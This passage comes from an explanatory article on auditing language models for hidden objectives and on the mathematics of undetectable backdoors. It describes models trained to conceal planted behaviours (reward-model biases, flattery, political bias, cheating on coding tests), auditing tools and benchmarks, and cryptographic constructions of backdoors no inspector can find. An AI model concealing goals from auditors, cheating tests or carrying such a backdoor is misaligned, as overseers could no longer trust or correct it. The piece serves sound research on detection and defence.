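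Questioning the model could still work if auditors bypassed the chat format. The concealment training covered what the model says as an assistant, so auditors can instead make it write the user's next message, much as Microsoft's scanner does. They can also give it an unfinished third-person text about an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes and have it complete the text by explaining why. In the original model, the first method revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At the second rate, 25 samples give a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. In the replication, both methods failed almost completely after the concealment training.

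### From a feature to the training documents

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined their Llama model with a standard sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. The auditors of the original model had used an autoencoder trained partly on the synthetic documents, which probably made the relevant features easier to find.

The researchers first summed each feature's activation at the token that marks the start of the model's answer, over all the prompts in one of their training sets. They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals, and feature 30277 stood out.

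They then found that this feature was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote whole numbers with needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits have no obvious connection, so a single feature active on all of them suggests a common cause.

The synthetic documents supplied that cause. The same feature was active on descriptions of the biases and on mentions of the Oxford study to which the documents attributed them. An auditor who traced the feature to these documents would find the objective described there.

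Finally, the researchers checked what the feature did in the original Llama model. It responded mostly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so knowing its normal meaning would not have revealed much.

The people who ran this demonstration already knew the answer, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a real audit team. The last step also required the training documents. An auditor who has those documents and has noticed the chocolate in the model's answers could search them for "chocolate". The feature is more useful to an auditor who has noticed nothing, because it groups the odd answers together.

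### Automated auditors play the same game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task by itself, and had it play repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. At a 13% success rate, four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the gain may come mainly from more tries.

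Anthropic says that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact words, were key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a few questions. The researchers acknowledge that they also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may overstate its ability.

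In 2026, Anthropic used the game again to test natural language autoencoders. One half of the autoencoder turns an activation into a written description, and the other half tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* argues that these tools suit auditing because they can reveal information that a model has but leaves out of its output. The blogger Philipp Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) that auditors with this tool won 12–15% of the time without the training data, four to five times as often as with the comparison methods. He adds that a plain keyword search finds the problem in seconds when auditors have the data.

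On this evidence, looking inside adds most when the training data is unavailable, as it usually is for a buyer.

### AuditBench

One model with one objective is a narrow test, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 with 14 hidden behaviours among them. One model flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another argues against AI regulation when specific laws come up.

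The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training used only examples of evasive answers, while the stronger training also penalised confessions. Combining these options gave four models for each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them correctly described the behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model in each configuration, almost 12,000 in all.

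| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

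The three best tools used a second language model to write and run many varied prompts. Without that model, the same techniques scored no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools used the model's internals. Two added a direction to the activations, either for honesty or for confessing. The others were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which applies the model's final scoring step to activations from a middle layer) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

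| Behaviour planted with | Training against confessions | Average change from the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Across all 56 models, these changes nearly cancel out. Much of the poor average comes from steering toward honesty, which made models claim faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads. Together, the other four tools score about three points above ordinary chat, still far behind the best prompting tools.

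Examining a model's internals helped a lot in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two prompting tools. The researchers had used this model and 11 others while developing their tools, so the improvement may be larger than it would be on an unfamiliar model.

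The comparison somewhat favours the prompting tools, because they generated new inputs and could take hints from the agent, whereas three of the internal tools read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. Those activations might show no sign of a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. The agent also failed to follow up on good evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

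Text completion probably did so well because models trained on documents readily write more of them. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on those models with either kind of concealment. On models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with only one kind of target can create false confidence in a tool.

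Models that don't conceal anything are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

### Are planted objectives too easy to find?

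Researchers deliberately trained these faults into all the models, so Anthropic's caveat about its sleeper-agent probes applies here too. Training on thousands of examples of one theme can leave traces that a natural fault might not. For example, a model trained to conceal a secret word may represent that word even when the prompt has nothing to do with it, so an auditor only has to look for a concept unrelated to the prompt.

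Some evidence of such traces comes from AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares each model's weights with those of a reference model and keeps only the strongest direction in the difference. This direction was enough to isolate planted behaviours, which suggests that fine-tuning concentrated them in a small part of the weight change.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly by planting the same quirk in different ways. They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They trained 61 small models (about a billion weights each) and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would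 then come mostly from how they had planted it.

In the most realistic version, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. An automated investigator with an activation oracle identified the quirk in these models 10.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% for trained models in general. They also trained 96 models on the answers of quirky ones. For those trained on the answers of another trained model, the average identification rate was 16.3%. The researchers suggest that specially written training data has an unnatural style, which a model doesn't pick up when it learns from another model's ordinary answers.

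So a success rate on planted behaviours depends partly on how the researchers planted them. Diluting the data with unrelated examples is an obvious remedy, but it didn't reliably make the quirks harder to find. Across eight comparisons with the activation oracle, dilution lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The models were tiny, the quirks were harmless, and even the most realistic quirks were planted deliberately, so a fault that arose naturally could be even harder to find.

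### Faults that arose by themselves

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd answers that models gave to ordinary prompts, without planting any behavior in the models. They then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 answered in 26 of 30 attempts that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

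The researchers then gave an automated predictor the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. The predictor could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders.

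None of the three tools improved predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all much stronger than the agent in AuditBench, so a weak auditor is unlikely to be the explanation. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

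Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had helped explain a model's behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Their test is somewhat artificial, because anybody with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability would be more valuable for questions that editing the model can't answer, such as whether it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. The tools in the study could also only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. This rules out methods such as the steering that exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

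## What mathematics says about finding Trojans

Researchers have evaluated all the detectors and audits so far experimentally, so each failure might only mean that nobody had built a good enough tool yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient detector can find certain Trojans if some well-known mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

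### Trojans that no efficient test can detect

These Trojans have no fixed trigger. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer they want. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a trainer who had sold a bank a loan classifier could charge applicants for advice on which digits of the requested amount to change.

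To define "undetectable", they imagine an inspector who receives a network without knowing whether honest or dishonest training produced it. The inspector may use any program A that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The Trojan is undetectable if, for every such program, the difference

|Pr(A reports a Trojan after dishonest training) − Pr(A reports a Trojan after honest training)|

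shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any similar fraction as n grows. Here n is a security parameter, which works much like the length of an encryption key.

What they proved depends on what the inspector can see:

| What the inspector can see | Networks covered | Problem that must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | Reversing a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to undo) |
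| All the weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions |
| All the weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network |

The result for query-only inspectors is very general, because it rests on one-way functions, which nearly all cryptography already relies on. Such an inspector can't find even one input on which the Trojaned model differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights may notice that the model contains a Trojan, but without the key they still can't find an input that sets it off. Trigger inversion would therefore fail on this model even if its weights raised suspicion.

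The results for inspectors who can see the weights are stronger but cover much simpler networks. In these networks, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The dishonest trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* quotes Ankur Moitra, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, who hopes the work will lead to "deeper and more complicated models".

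### Are real Trojans like this?

The proofs show that undetectable Trojans can exist, but not that anybody uses them. Most of the Trojans in the earlier cases came from poisoned training examples, and many left traces that detectors found. The proofs also don't cover the networks that most buyers use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box result requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 work left open whether a Trojan in a general model could be undetectable to someone who can see the weights.

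Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies on poisoned data can't get the protection of a secret key. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels on the examples. Training on those examples produces a model that reacts only to triggers, so the model is itself a trigger detector. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a detector too. So an attacker can't use poisoned data to plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from examples.

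Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker and the defender became more successful together. When the key made recovering the rule a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems, because in those theorems the attacker tampers with the random numbers instead of the labels. It also helps the bank less than it seems to. The attacker planted the lantern phrase with a few hundred applications, so the bank might need a few hundred that it already knew to be triggered or clean. If it had those, it would already have noticed the lanterns. The result matters more for triggers such as a writing style, where an attacker can produce a new example for every one the defender blocks. It covers only recovering the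 rule, not noticing that a Trojan exists or removing it.

### A Trojan that unlimited computing power would not reveal

The 2022 white-box results assume an inspector with limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) drops that assumption for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n inputs to m values, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

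The trainer's secret is a list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input x gives a different input that the network treats as almost identical. The trainer can't use z to choose the output, but could use it to make a system that compares pictures mistake one for another. In a small test on pictures of clothes, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than to a random picture of another boot.

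Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the statistical distance between honest and Trojaned networks is at most √(m/n). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this bound is 0.1, so even a perfect inspector who saw both kinds equally often would be right at most 55% of the time. The trainer's advantage over anyone else in finding such pairs grows roughly as 2^(n/m), which is 2¹⁰⁰ in this example.

This is possible because honest networks of this type contain such pairs too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can find them, but the dishonest trainer generates the first layer in a way that reveals one to the trainer. An inspector with unlimited time could find the pairs, but would also find them in honest networks. The important difference is whether the trainer knows a pair, and no examination of the weights can reveal that.

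Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the 2022 Trojan for cosine networks can efficiently find alterations that work better than the trainer's own, a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Bogdanov's group adds that a 2024 construction covers some deeper networks and language models, but depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use. Even the honest models in that construction must contain scrambled programs.

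### A game with a random trigger

A defender may have an easier task if they only need to decide whether one particular input is a trigger, as in mechanistic anomaly detection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The game uses functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1. They all come from an agreed class F, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

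1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a Trojaned function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description and can get its answers on more random inputs from D. The defender then accepts or rejects.

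The defender wins by accepting the honest pair or rejecting the Trojaned one, so random guessing wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The order of the moves matters. Suppose each function in F approves exactly one loan application and refers all the others to a clerk, and all applications are equally likely. If the attacker knew x\* before choosing f, they could pick an f that approves only x\* and an f\* that approves only some other random application. Whether the defender received f or f\*, they would almost always see a function that approves one application, together with an unrelated application that it refers, and could only guess. Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses f before learning x\*, so f\* nearly always has to be the function that approves x\*. The defender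 can win almost every time by rejecting any application that the function approves.

### How complicated the functions can be

Without limits on computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in F can label in every possible way. In the class above, for any application, some function approves it and others refer it, so the VC dimension is at least 1. No function approves two applications, so the dimension is exactly 1. If the functions could approve any group of up to three applications, the dimension would be 3.

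Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

where Θ allows for a constant factor. A defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The defender collects the suspect function's answers to about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. At most about a fifth of such samples include an input where f and f\* disagree. The defender repeats the process many times and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer. The bank could similarly train small models on its suspect model's answers to ordinary applications. Their training data would probably contain no lanterns, so they would refer an application that the suspect model approves because of a lantern.

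Although a rarer Trojan is harder to find by ordinary testing, this method catches it more easily because each replacement can learn from more examples without picking up the Trojan.

The attacker's best strategy explains the limit. If the VC dimension is d, the attacker can take d inputs that F can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and choose f as a random labelling of them. Flipping the trigger's label changes the output on 1/d of the inputs and produces another random labelling, so the altered function doesn't look unusual. Large networks generally have a very high VC dimension. For a model with a VC dimension of 8 billion, the guarantee would cover only Trojans that affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion.

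### Defending in a reasonable time

The method that achieves this confidence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that a faster version exists, making F efficiently defendable, if F is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time program can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a function that is right on nearly all inputs. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently PAC learnable, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random answers.

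With decision trees, a defender can do better by looking inside. A tree applies a series of yes/no questions to the input, ending at a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a share 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a particular leaf k questions down, so a Trojan that affects very few inputs usually needs a deep leaf. The defender only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a depth of 30 questions, so false alarms at that depth would be very rare.

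Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the way a function computes its answer. They describe an obstacle found by Thomas Read, who built a logical formula that differs from a simple one on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, although every gate in it receives each combination of 0s and 1s at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checked each gate for rare activity would see nothing wrong. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. Someone inspecting a neural network could likewise miss a Trojan by dividing the network into the wrong parts.

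If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits (programs built from simple logic gates). Even when f\* is wrong only on the trigger, and the defender has the trigger and the whole circuit, no polynomial-time method does noticeably better than guessing. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so no efficient method can defend every possible network.

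Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that kind of obfuscation, though a trained network might be hard to read in a looser sense. They also point out that, in their construction, a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily identify the trigger. Records of how a model was built could therefore help defenders when examining the finished model does not.

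### Removing a Trojan without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a defender might remove even an undetectable Trojan, just as a person can wash off germs without seeing them.

The 2022 paper had already proposed adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. This cancels small alterations made with a secret key, but only if the defender knows roughly how large they can be. An attacker can also defeat the defense by corrupting the model's answers on all inputs close to a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

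Goldwasser and Shafer's group instead query the model at random points across its whole range. Suppose the correct credit score is 10 plus twice an applicant's income in thousands, but a Trojan gives one applicant with an income of 50 a score of 900. To correct that score, the bank queries the model at two random incomes, say 20 and 30, and gets scores of 50 and 70. The straight line through those points gives a score of 110 at an income of 50. The bank repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, in case the Trojan also affects some of those scores.

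Small errors grow in the process. If the two answers had been 49 and 71, the estimate would have been 115. With n inputs instead of one, the basic method needs a model whose usual errors are about 20n times smaller than the error the buyer will accept.

The method works under three conditions:

- The model must be accurate on most inputs. The buyer can check this with a modest number of labelled examples.
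- The correct answers must nearly follow a simple kind of rule. The researchers have methods for linear rules, polynomials and "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few yes/no inputs.
- Inputs must be spread evenly over a known range.

Photographs and written loan applications don't meet these conditions. If the bank's decisions did follow a nearly linear rule, the bank might do better to write down that rule and use it instead of an opaque model, as Rudin recommends. The method still saves some work compared with learning a linear rule from scratch, which requires more examples as n grows. The basic method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on n.

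The repair guarantees that the answer will be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The answer can be wrong, but the attacker can't cause a large error for an applicant of their choice. With the basic linear method, the attacker can still move the answer anywhere within the allowed margin.

The results from Goldwasser and Shafer's group protect against an attacker who chooses the input but not the underlying problem. In Christiano's game, the attacker chooses the problem and the input is drawn at random, so neither defence covers an attacker who controls both.

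### Inspecting weights and trusting suppliers

The value of a clean scan depends on what the attacker could control. An outsider who puts poisoned pages on the web can't choose a model's weights or the random numbers used in training, so they can't use the 2022 white-box constructions. A dishonest supplier controls both, and comparing the model with its original weights doesn't help if the same supplier made the original.

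A buyer could ask the supplier for a mathematical proof that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and Kim's group warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant their white-box Trojans. The buyer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that it generated them properly, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof is much harder to arrange when the buyer relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model. A supplier could also pass the check with a Trojaned model if it followed the procedure honestly but trained on poisoned web pages.

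A buyer might also hope to destroy a hidden Trojan with further training. Goldwasser and Kim's group proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent. A buyer would probably notice, because fine-tuning the model for a new task would have no effect. The group left open whether its white-box Trojans could survive further training.

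The trainer of one of Bogdanov's networks can also use its secret, z, to prove that they trained it. If the trainer publishes z, anyone can check that the network gives nearly the same output on z as on an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have found z in a reasonable time. Publishing z would let everyone use the Trojan, but the trainer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know z without revealing it. The buyer would then know who made the model, and also that its maker can use the Trojan.
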